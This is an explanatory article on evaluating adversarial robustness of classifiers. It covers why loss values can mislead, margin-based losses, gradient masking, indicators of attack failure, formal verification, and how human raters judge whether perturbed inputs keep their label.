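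They also looked for the effect in trained networks by comparing one CIFAR-10 network with eight others. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the reference network. This held under the usual limit on each input's perturbation and under two looser limits on an average perturbation size over all inputs. They also found unaltered photographs that one network mislabelled with a lower loss than another network had when it answered correctly. They chose those photographs to show the effect, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

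A network's average loss can be a poor guide to how it classifies individual images, even without an attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained by Carlini and Wagner had a mean loss of 1.2 on validation images and classified 80% of them correctly. If every image had a loss of 1.2, the network would be giving each true label a probability of 0.30. The average more likely comes from many images with a small loss and some with a very large one, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and a single confident error can outweigh dozens of right answers.

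A low average does establish something. Under the highest-score rule, every mistake has a loss of at least ln 2 and no loss is negative, so

share of mistakes ≤ mean loss / ln 2.

If the mean loss over ten inputs is 0.168, at most 24% of them can be misclassified, which means two inputs, and the attack did cause two mistakes. A mean of 0.598 allows up to eight mistakes, but there were none. For the Carlini and Wagner network, the formula gives a limit of 173%, so it doesn't restrict the number of mistakes. The mean guarantees at least one mistake only when it is above ln K, because at least one input must then have a loss above ln K.

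Robey and colleagues build their main argument on this asymmetry. Lowering the loss makes sense when training a classifier because the error rate can't exceed the loss. When an attacker raises the loss, more mistakes become possible but don't have to occur. Robey and colleagues write that the attacker's solution "is not guaranteed to increase the classification error".

### The sign of a margin

A good objection is that cross-entropy is the wrong loss to look at. Some attacks instead maximise the margin, which is the best wrong label's score minus the true label's, and a positive margin means the input is misclassified.

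This is correct, but only the sign of the margin shows the misclassification. Under the highest-score rule, a positive margin means that the input is misclassified. A rise in the margin, like a rise in cross-entropy, does not establish this. In the three-label example, the attack on cross-entropy raised the margin substantially, from −1 to −0.2, without changing the label. The other candidate had a margin of 0.13, and its label changed. In the CIFAR-10 pair, the margin is −0.40 for candidate A and 0.50 for candidate B, so it ranks the two correctly, whereas cross-entropy did not.

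Robey and colleagues prove a stronger result for the largest margin within the whole budget. If it is positive, the candidate that reaches it is a misclassification. If it is zero or negative, no candidate within the budget gives a wrong label the highest score. Cross-entropy has no such property, as the three-label example shows. (The result is about the true maximum. An attack that stops at a negative margin may simply not have found the maximum.)

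The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is a rescaled margin that Croce and Hein use in their set of attacks. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit:

DLR = (largest wrong logit − true logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

The divisor is positive except in ties, so dividing by it does not change the sign. For candidate A the DLR is −0.402/1.124 = −0.36, and for candidate B it is 0.503/3.738 = 0.13. The division shrinks the two magnitudes by different factors, which does not matter if a tester looks only at the sign.

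An average margin does not show how many inputs have a positive margin and are therefore misclassified. In the example with ten inputs, the margin in probabilities is −0.10 for an input at 0.55, 0.10 for one at 0.45 and −0.98 for one at 0.99. The attack with no successes has a mean margin of −0.10, and the attack with two successes has a mean of −0.76. The average margin, like the average cross-entropy, makes the attack with no successes look stronger. Counting the positive margins avoids this problem.

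The margin must also be computed from the system's actual decision rule and the input it actually receives. The German loan application had a positive ordinary margin of 0.45 before the attack, even though the system was correctly rejecting it. The relevant quantity for that system is τ − s, which was −0.083 before the attack and 0.065 after. Attacks on images usually treat pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding slightly weakens an attack. A margin that is barely positive before rounding can be negative in the file, so they count successes only after rounding.

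### Seven objectives tested against their own condition

A loss can also be written so that its value does reveal the decision. For targeted attacks with a chosen label t, Carlini and Wagner look for a function f of the candidate that is zero or negative if and only if the classifier outputs t. "If" means that f ≤ 0 is enough to show success, and "only if" means that every success has f ≤ 0. They list seven functions. Low values of f are good for the attacker, the reverse of the margin used so far.

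In the table, F_t is the probability of the target label and Z_t is its logit. F_max and Z_max are the largest probability and largest logit among the other labels. The superscript ⁺ means that negative values are replaced with 0, and softplus(u) is ln(1 + eᵘ). The middle column gives the condition for f ≤ 0 for each formula as printed.

| Objective as printed | f ≤ 0 exactly when | Does the condition hold? |
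|---|---|---|
| f₁ = −(cross-entropy against t) + 1 | F_t ≤ 0.368 | No, in either direction |
| f₂ = (F_max − F_t)⁺ | F_t ≥ F_max | Yes, apart from ties |
| f₃ = softplus(F_max − F_t) − ln 2 | F_t ≥ F_max | Yes, apart from ties |
| f₄ = (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | F_t ≥ 0.5 | Enough to show success, but not necessary with more than two labels |
| f₅ = −ln(2F_t − 2) | never | No, the logarithm is undefined |
| f₆ = (Z_max − Z_t)⁺ | Z_t ≥ Z_max | Yes, apart from ties |
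| f₇ = softplus(Z_max − Z_t) − ln 2 | Z_t ≥ Z_max | Yes, apart from ties |

The four that pass all use the difference between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Both f₃ and f₇ subtract ln 2 because softplus(0) = ln 2, so they equal zero exactly when the two scores are equal.

f₄ looks at the target's probability alone. If the target has more than half, it must win. But it can win with less: a target at 0.40 beats rivals at 0.35 and 0.25, and f₄ is still 0.10. A tester who used f₄ ≤ 0 as the check for success would never count a false success, ties aside, but would miss real ones. With two labels the gap disappears, as it does for cross-entropy.

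f₁ has its sign the wrong way round. An image that gives the target 1% of the probability has f₁ = −3.6, which would count as a success, and one that gives it 99% has f₁ = 0.99, which would not. Reversing the sign makes the condition F_t ≥ 0.368, and this still fails in both directions. A target at 0.40 meets it and loses to a rival at 0.55. A target at 0.30 doesn't meet it, and wins if nine rivals share the other 0.70 equally. The paper may have meant the loss against the correct label, as in an untargeted attack, but that doesn't rescue the formula either. Candidate A from the CIFAR-10 pair has a loss of 1.196, which makes f₁ negative, and the network labelled it correctly.

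f₅ fails for a simpler reason. F_t can't be more than 1, so 2F_t − 2 is never positive and has no logarithm. The intended formula was probably −ln(2F_t), which is zero or negative when F_t ≥ 0.5 and so behaves like f₄. It is also the cross-entropy against the target minus ln 2, which is the constant that f₁ needed in place of 1.

These slips matter to anyone who judges an attack's success by the value of f. They matter much less to the search, because a constant such as 1 or ln 2 doesn't change the slope that an attack follows. The experiments presumably ran with corrected versions of f₁ and f₅, because attacks using them reached a randomly chosen target on all 1,000 test inputs. Attacks using f₂ and f₃, which meet the condition as printed, reached the target on only 44% to 74% of inputs, depending on how they kept pixel values in the legal range.

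## Why attacks still follow a loss, and what a failed attack shows

A higher loss doesn't prove a misclassification, but most attacks still try to increase a loss because the decision has no useful gradient. Its gradient is zero wherever the label stays the same and undefined where the label changes. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives the same reason why training doesn't use gradient descent on the error count. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero, so PGD on the decision would never leave its starting point.

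Decision-based attacks need no loss because they use only the label the model returns. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that these attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run until they stop improving. But a label gives very little information per query, so an attacker who can compute gradients usually starts with a loss.

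### Three losses, and what rescaling does to them

Attacks commonly use three losses: cross-entropy, the margin computed from the logits (the margin loss), and DLR, which divides that margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. DLR needs at least three labels, so it can't be used against a loan model with only two.

Now multiply every logit by the same positive number. Their order stays the same, so the classifier makes exactly the same decision on every possible input. The losses don't all stay the same. Here are three versions of a classifier whose true label has the largest logit:

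| Logits | Probability on wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.335 | 0.408 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 400, 200, 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

What matters to an attack is the gradient. For cross-entropy it is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, where z_y is the true label's logit and the sum runs over the wrong labels.

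Every term is multiplied by the probability of one or more wrong labels, so the gradient shrinks as the classifier grows more confident. With exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. But neural networks usually run in single precision, a number format that can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row of the table, the computer rounds the wrong labels' probabilities to zero, so every entry of the gradient becomes zero and PGD stops changing the input. The margin loss has the gradient ∇z_m − ∇z_y, where z_m is the largest wrong logit. This gradient is 200 times as large as before and has the same signs, while DLR's gradient is unchanged.

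Rounding distorts the gradient well before the gradient disappears. With logits of 40, 20 and 0, the wrong labels share a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Single precision can represent that number, but it rounds 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1. The computed factor (1 − p_y) is then zero while the pᵢ are not, so the gradient keeps the terms that raise the wrong logits but loses the term that lowers the true one.

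Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD barely lowered the network's accuracy. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In a separate test on the full test set, accuracy with the original logits was 81.30% on clean images, 78.94% under PGD on cross-entropy, and 40.21% under PGD on the margin loss.

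Logits can also be too small. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) studied 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. Two had logits that were all close to zero, so no label ever got much more than half of the probability. Rescaling the logits of one of these networks to a fixed range cut its accuracy under a cross-entropy attack from 52.34% to 18.29%.

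Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to a loss that hardly changes from step to step. The gradient formula suggests a further reason. If all ten labels have a probability of about 0.1, cross-entropy gives the nine wrong labels about the same weight, and the attack uses its budget to raise all of them, although only one has to overtake the true label. Larger logits concentrate the weight on the wrong label with the highest probability.

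### How much the choice of loss matters

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for robustness under L-infinity budgets. In the version of PGD that most often did best, each step carries over part of the previous one, and the attack takes 100 steps from each of five starting points. It left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. (Lower means a stronger attack.)

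Two networks account for about two thirds of the average gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss. One is the network with the very large logits. The other kept 85.72% robust accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.53% under the margin loss, so a tester who used only cross-entropy would have been wrong about it by 85 points. For most of the 43 networks, cross-entropy alone would have given nearly the right result. It was the stronger of the two losses on 17 of them, though always by less than 1.5 points.

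Croce and Hein also built Auto-PGD, which halves its step size whenever progress stalls. It lowered the averages to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Maximizing cross-entropy more effectively lowered the average by less than one point, while switching to another loss lowered it by four or five.

Later work has continued to find slightly better losses. Schwinn and colleagues noticed that attacks push most images toward a few wrong labels, such as "dog" for a cat, so they added random noise to the network's outputs to push images toward other labels too. Their loss beat the three older ones on all 19 networks, by 13.8 points on the one with tiny logits and by less than 2.5 points on each of the others.

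In 2025 Liu and colleagues, who published the pair of CIFAR-10 candidates in which the failed attack had the higher loss, tested a staged attack. It first lowers the true label's probability, then uses a ratio similar to DLR to push down the lower-ranked labels one after another, so that the freed probability collects on a single wrong label. The table gives the error rates they measured on CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways to resist attacks. Each attack had 1,000 steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

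| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.15% | 52.62% | 49.61% | 52.86% | 53.30% |
| MART | 45.91% | 48.16% | 46.81% | 50.36% | 52.35% |
| HAT | 46.47% | 46.96% | 47.04% | 47.08% | 47.94% |
| LOAT | 45.31% | 47.67% | 46.13% | 47.71% | 48.72% |

These are error rates, so higher means a stronger attack, and they include the 13% to 19% of images that the networks get wrong without any attack. Cross-entropy came last on all four networks under this budget. Under an L2 budget of 1.0, the margin loss did much worse than cross-entropy on two of the same networks, with 48.35% against 59.02% on MART. So none of the losses compared is a safe choice on its own, except perhaps the new one, whose inventors ran the comparison.

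The staged method also beat AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together, by 0.2 to 0.7 points on each of the four networks. The margins are small, but they represent images that a tester using AutoAttack would have reported as safe.

### What makes a loss good for attacking

Tramèr and colleagues say that raising the loss should always raise the attack's success rate, and they call a loss with this property consistent. A loss can be hard to maximise, as cross-entropy is when the logits are huge, and better optimisation or rescaling may fix that. A loss can also be highest at an input that doesn't change the model's decision, and then even a perfect search for the maximum would fail.

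Their clearest example is a defence with one detector for each label. Each detector gives the input a score, and the system outputs the label with the highest score, or rejects the input if that score is too low. The original evaluation of the defence used an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong labels' detectors. Suppose the "cat" detector gives a picture of a cat 3 and the "dog" detector gives it 1. An attack that raises both scores by 2 raises its loss from 1 to 3, but the system still outputs "cat".

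Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time. They maximised that label's score minus the highest other score until the target label had the highest score, then maximised only its score so that the system wouldn't reject the input. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs, robust accuracy fell to 37%, from 55% under the original attack.

The margin loss meets the requirement for a plain classifier but not for a system with a detector or a special threshold, because it leaves those parts out.

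Rescaling can't fix every poor loss either. Tramèr and colleagues studied a network that picks the label whose fixed target point is nearest to the input's internal features. Its largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, which looks like the scaling problem, but dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network's decision depends on the distances to the target points, and when they minimised the distance to each wrong label's point, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

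### Adversarial consistency is about training

Learning theorists also call losses consistent, but they mean something else, and their best-known result is easy to misread as a statement about attacks.

The theory covers two labels, +1 and −1. A classifier computes a number f(x) and outputs +1 if it is positive. The loss is φ(f(x)) when the true label is +1 and φ(−f(x)) when it is −1, where φ falls as its argument rises. For example, two-label cross-entropy uses φ(a) = ln(1 + exp(−a)). The adversarial surrogate risk is the average, over inputs, of the highest loss that any candidate within the budget can reach. Training is meant to make this risk small. The adversarial classification risk is the share of inputs for which some candidate within the budget is misclassified.

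A loss is adversarially consistent if the following holds for every possible distribution of the data: whenever a sequence of classifiers brings the surrogate risk down to its minimum, it brings the classification risk down to its minimum too. The exact condition is that for some number a,

½ (φ(a) + φ(−a)) < φ(0).

No convex loss can satisfy this, because the average of a convex function's values at a and −a is at least its value at 0. Cross-entropy is convex, so it isn't adversarially consistent. One loss that satisfies the condition is the clipped loss that equals 1 for a ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at a = 1 and stays there. At a = 1, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1.

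In the standard counterexample, both labels are spread evenly over the same ball, whose radius equals the attacker's budget. The classifier has f = 0.01 everywhere except at the centre, where f = −0.01. An attacker can move any +1 input to the centre, where it is misclassified. The −1 inputs are already misclassified, except at the centre, where a tiny step is enough to make them wrong. The adversarial error is therefore 100%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always outputs +1. Yet the first classifier's adversarial cross-entropy is 0.698, close to the lowest possible value of 0.693. Replacing 0.01 with ever smaller numbers brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0.693 while the error stays at 100%.

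Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that if the data have a density, a convex loss such as cross-entropy is consistent for them exactly when the most robust classifier is unique, ignoring differences that don't affect the risk. If the two labels follow bell curves of equal width in one dimension, the classifier is unique in this sense as long as the budget is less than half the distance between the two centres. General conditions are still an open problem. Frank's 2025 paper shows that for adversarially consistent losses, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. For convex losses, its bounds depend on the data.

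These results concern which classifier training produces, and they assume that the attacker finds the highest loss exactly for every classifier. An actual attack works on one input to a classifier that is already fixed. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss φ falls strictly as f rises, so the candidate with the highest loss for a +1 input also has the lowest f. If any candidate within the budget is misclassified, that one is. The result that no convex loss is adversarially consistent therefore doesn't mean that attacks on cross-entropy miss misclassifications. When an attack does miss one, either the search stopped short of the maximum or, with three or more labels, the candidate with the highest loss is classified correctly.

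### One success is proof, and one failure is not

An attacker needs only one successful candidate to show that a classifier is vulnerable at some input. Anyone can verify the candidate by measuring its distance from the clean input, checking its validity and running the classifier on it. Neither the loss nor the method used to find the candidate affects the result.

To show that the classifier is safe at that input, the tester has to rule out every candidate. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 whole numbers, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each of them take up to 17 values. That makes roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidates, and an attack with 1,000 steps tries about 1,000 of them. Following gradients makes the attack far better than a random search, but a failure means only that this search, with this loss and these settings, found no adversarial example.

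The robust accuracy measured with a set of attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Re-tests suggest that published figures are often well above the true one. When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published networks, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the defences they tested, which came from leading conferences and had nearly all already faced attacks designed for them. They suggest as an informal rule that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust.

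A failed attack can still be informative. Tramèr and colleagues didn't get the detector defence down to zero, but they doubt that anyone could push it much lower, though they say this is an empirical judgement. The defence is simple and shows no sign of spoiling gradients, and doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 random restarts took off only one more point.

### Six ways for an attack to miss

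Some attacks fail because of faults in the attack itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six of these faults, each with an automatic check and a remedy.

| What goes wrong | How to detect it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it | Compute it on a few inputs and look for zeros or errors | When computing gradients, pretend that the awkward component passes its input through unchanged |
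| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Average over many random draws |
| The attack finds a misclassified input and returns a later one that isn't | Check the decision at every step | Keep the misclassified input |
| The attack stops too soon | Over the last ten steps, the best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range | Use more steps or a larger step size |
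| The attack works on a substitute for the real system | The candidate fools the substitute but not the system | Include every component of the system in the attack |
| The search gets stuck where no misclassified input is within reach | Remove the budget altogether and see whether the attack still fails | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe attacks that find a successful input but return a failed one, and they call the indicator of this problem "silent success". PGD takes a fixed number of steps and returns the last candidate. If the candidate was misclassified at step 60 but correctly classified again at step 100, the tester records a failure. When the researchers checked the four most used Python libraries for such attacks (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), all of their PGD implementations worked this way. The original attack had discarded a success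 on 23% of the inputs for one defence that makes the loss jump about, and on 33% for another that randomly shifts and rotates images.

With cross-entropy, returning the candidate with the highest loss instead of the last one isn't enough, because a correctly classified candidate can have the highest loss, as in the three-label example from Robey and colleagues. The attack has to run the real decision rule at every step and keep any candidate that is misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues did this in their attack on a defence that combines many networks. Together with more starting points and a separate attack on each wrong label, this check lowered the defence's accuracy from just under 20% to under 5%. The defence's original evaluation had reported 57%.

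The other faults can be just as costly. Pintor and colleagues re-ran the original tests of seven defences on 100 inputs each and then repaired the attacks:

- A network trained so that its softmax output saturates had kept 95% accuracy, because its gradients had vanished. An attack on its logits left 1%.
- A group of networks trained to differ from one another had kept 48% under PGD with 10 steps. With 100 steps, accuracy was 0%.
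- A classifier that compresses each image before labelling it had kept 74%, because the attackers had built their candidates on a copy without the compression. An attack that included an approximation of the compression left 1%.
- A network with a detector had kept 77% under a version of PGD that used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The restored sign and more steps left 1%.

The missing sign in the last case matters because, without it, PGD's steps shrink with the cross-entropy gradient. Tramèr and colleagues, who examined the same defence, report that this gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when a classifier is confident and can be as large as 1 when two labels are almost tied. They became suspicious because attacks in the defence's own evaluation succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss, and the two rates usually differ by a few percentage points.

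DLR can also fail. One of the seven defences adds a "reject" label, and the model's scores tend to be almost identical for unusual inputs. The divisor in DLR then becomes extremely small, which makes the loss uninformative. Auto-PGD reduced that defence's accuracy to 20% with DLR and to 2% with cross-entropy.

The test without a budget is a useful check on the search. With unlimited changes, the attacker could turn the input into a real picture from another class, so a misclassified input certainly exists and an attack that still fails has a fault. Pintor and colleagues ran this test with Auto-PGD on six well-regarded robust networks. The attack failed on all ten sampled inputs for one network and on two to five of the ten for the others, and they call these evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong a verdict on the reported accuracies. The test shows that the search can get stuck far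 from the clean input, but it doesn't show whether the search also misses misclassified inputs within the small budget, and they didn't find lower accuracies for these six networks.

A classifier may still be vulnerable even if none of the six warnings appears. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

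### What formal verification adds

For a simple enough classifier, a calculation can replace the search. Suppose a loan model's score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and an L-infinity budget lets each field move by up to 0.05. The score can fall by at most 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175. If an application's score is 0.20 above the rejection threshold, no change within the budget will get it accepted.

Formal verification extends this kind of reasoning to neural networks by computing an upper limit on the margin over the whole set of allowed inputs. If that limit is negative, every candidate in the set gets the right label. For the earlier three-label classifier, with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ and clean input (0, −1), an L-infinity budget of 0.4 keeps the true label's logit at or above 0.6 and the other two at or below 0.4. The margin is therefore at most −0.2, and the decision can't change. With a budget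 of 0.6, the candidate (0.6, −0.4) gives the true label a logit of 0.4 and label 3 a logit of 0.6, which changes the decision, so no proof is possible.

The limits become loose for larger networks. Suppose two units both output x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each unit gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the calculated limit on the margin can be positive even though no misclassified candidate exists. Each input is therefore proved safe, shown vulnerable by a candidate, or left undecided.

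Croce and Hein give an example where the undecided group is small. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier that its developers had trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its clean accuracy was 98.38%. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. Attack results alone were less conclusive, since the developers' own attack had reduced accuracy only to 96.38%.

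A proof like this covers only the set of inputs within 0.3 of those particular test images, with pixel values in the legal range. An operator who wants a guarantee for a new image has to run the verification again. The proof doesn't cover a larger budget or a different measure of distance. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can put it outside the set, because the pixels along its edge change from black to white. The proof also applies to the network as the verifier modelled it, so it doesn't cover a threshold or compression step added later. It assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in the set, and whether that's true depends on the norm budget.

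## What a norm budget guarantees and what validity adds

A norm budget guarantees only that the numbers in an input have changed by at most ε under the chosen measure. A tester who counts every changed decision within the budget as a mistake also assumes that a small change keeps the true label and produces an input that could occur. Carlini and colleagues point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes do not alter the true class.

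*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a norm budget as a way of spreading labels. A person labels one picture, and every picture close enough to it gets the same label without anyone having to look. It is hard to score a classifier automatically on pictures outside those neighbourhoods. The measure was proposed as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solutions would carry over to harder ones.

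### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

Suppose a loan model stores employment as two numbers, (1, 0) for "employed" and (0, 1) for "unemployed". Changing that one answer moves both numbers by 1, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 forbids it, although people often lose their jobs. The same budget allows (0.9, 0.1), which is not a valid answer. A tester could instead limit the number of changed answers to one. Moving from employed to unemployed is then the smallest possible change, but it may well affect whether the borrower repays, so a model that starts rejecting the application may be right.

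Programs show the opposite problem, because a large change can leave the true label the same. Malware writers already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, so two malicious copies can differ in many bytes and still do the same thing to the victim's computer.

Even for pictures, where norm budgets fit best, a change can be large in norm and leave the meaning intact, as when a digit moves sideways by one pixel. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They altered only the background, defined as pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel, and set no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Raising the budget wouldn't properly account for this attack, because a budget large enough to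 include these pictures would also include pictures of other digits.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch altered in two ways. One version has a pineapple where the bird was, and the other has random noise that a viewer can't see. Each change has an L2 size of 19, so any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

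A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding a perfect one is provably as hard as the original classification task. A perfect measure would put every input closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Anyone who had one could classify a new input without error by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

### Pictures whose true label changes within the budget

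Without using a classifier, Tramèr and colleagues looked for label-changing images within the budgets that researchers use for handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the training images of other digits, shifting and rotating them slightly, for the closest match. It then altered the test image to look more like that match, within the budget. One member of the team also edited 50 images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

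Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label different from the original one.

| Images | Raters agreed on a new digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels changed on average in the successes | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, made by program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, edited by hand | 26% |
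| L-infinity 0.4, made by program | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, edited by hand | 88% |

The raters were reliable on unaltered digits. All of them gave the same label to 98 of 100 images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

These images show a limit of robustness proofs. One classifier was proven to have test accuracy of at least 87% against any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 program-made images at that budget, it kept the original label 96% of the time, in line with the proof. Yet it agreed with the raters on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it concerns the clean image's label, which people no longer thought was right for the changed image.

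The raters saw a new digit in 44 of the 50 hand-edited images at 0.4. A classifier that always agreed with the raters would therefore count as fooled on all 44 under the corrupted-instance test.

Training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. On the images within 0.3 that raters judged to have changed digit, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for that budget never did. These percentages are based on a few dozen images at most. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks trained with larger budgets agreed with the raters less often. Even training with budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement compared with no robustness training.

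*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how this can happen. Its classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. A black pixel can then rise from 0 to 0.4 without any effect, which makes the classifier very robust in the L-infinity sense. But someone could use changes of that size to draw a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, and after rounding the network would receive exactly the same input as before.

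Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can ignore such changes and still do well on the test set because the standard digits are centred and tidy, so crude clues work better on them than on handwriting in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and changes of up to 0.4 don't affect it. Training on shifted and rotated digits as well made the networks agree more with the raters, though those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

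A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is large, and the digits are very simple pictures. The standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03, which sounds much safer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this smaller budget by attacking their best network with AutoAttack. The network kept 73.71% accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs and got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of those 2,629. A photograph counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 counted as invalid, and in 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network.

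Removing the 727 invalid candidates raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, so label changes account for nearly six percentage points of its apparent failures. The exact figure is uncertain because the raters were few and belonged to the research team. It also probably depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack a robustly trained network fooled people more easily than images made to attack an ordinary one, so the share of invalid candidates may grow as classifiers improve.

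### Four things that "valid" can mean

So far "valid" has mostly meant that the true label stays the same. Researchers use the word for at least four different conditions:

1. The input is possible in its domain. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, give the example of a network record that marks a connection as UDP and also has TCP flags. Those flags belong to a different protocol, so no real connection produces such a record.
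2. The attacker is able to produce it, with the access and tools that the test assumes.
3. Its true label is the same as the clean input's.
4. It doesn't look suspicious to a person or system that checks inputs.

An input can meet some of these and fail others. Here are four things a loan applicant who is likely to default might try.

| Change to the application | Possible | Within the applicant's power | True label kept | Not suspicious |
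|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 30 years with one employer at age 25 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Deletes a past default from the credit bureau's files | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Pays off other debts before applying | yes | yes | perhaps not | yes |
| Claims an income of $8 million | yes | yes | yes | no |

Paying off debts is the interesting case. If the model then accepts the applicant, it may simply have responded correctly to a better borrower.

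Which conditions matter depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to get past a copyright filter. The stream has to remain watchable, but it needn't look innocent to the viewers, who are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping or a thick border. People on a banned list who want to walk past both a face-recognition camera and a security guard can wear any disguise, provided the guard sees an ordinary uncovered face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone alone can show the camera anything, because nobody else is watching.

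Software testers have studied the difference between an input being valid and its label staying the same. They use test generators, which are programs that alter or invent inputs until a classifier makes a mistake. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the domain. It needn't keep its original label or be realistic. For example, a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look absurd and still clearly show an animal. Riccio and Tonella collected images from five generators and had two people judge each one. Of the house-number images from a generator called Sinvad, 90% showed some digit and so were valid. All of them had started as a 5, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. For the rest, a classifier that answered something other than 5 may have been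 right.

The choice of condition can even change which tool looks best. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared generators built on three kinds of image-making network, with 364 human assessors. Each generator had 100 attempts at making a handwritten digit that a classifier would get wrong. These are the results with the larger of two step sizes:

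| Image-making network | Misclassified | Of those, people saw a digit | Of those, people saw the original digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| Generative adversarial network | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Diffusion model | 87 | 35 | 12 |

The autoencoder has the highest success rate until success also requires the label to stay the same. The adversarial network then has the highest rate, but its lead over the autoencoder is small enough to be chance. The autoencoder's success rate is 99%, 73% or 36%, depending on how the tester defines success, and any of these is an honest figure if the tester states the definition.

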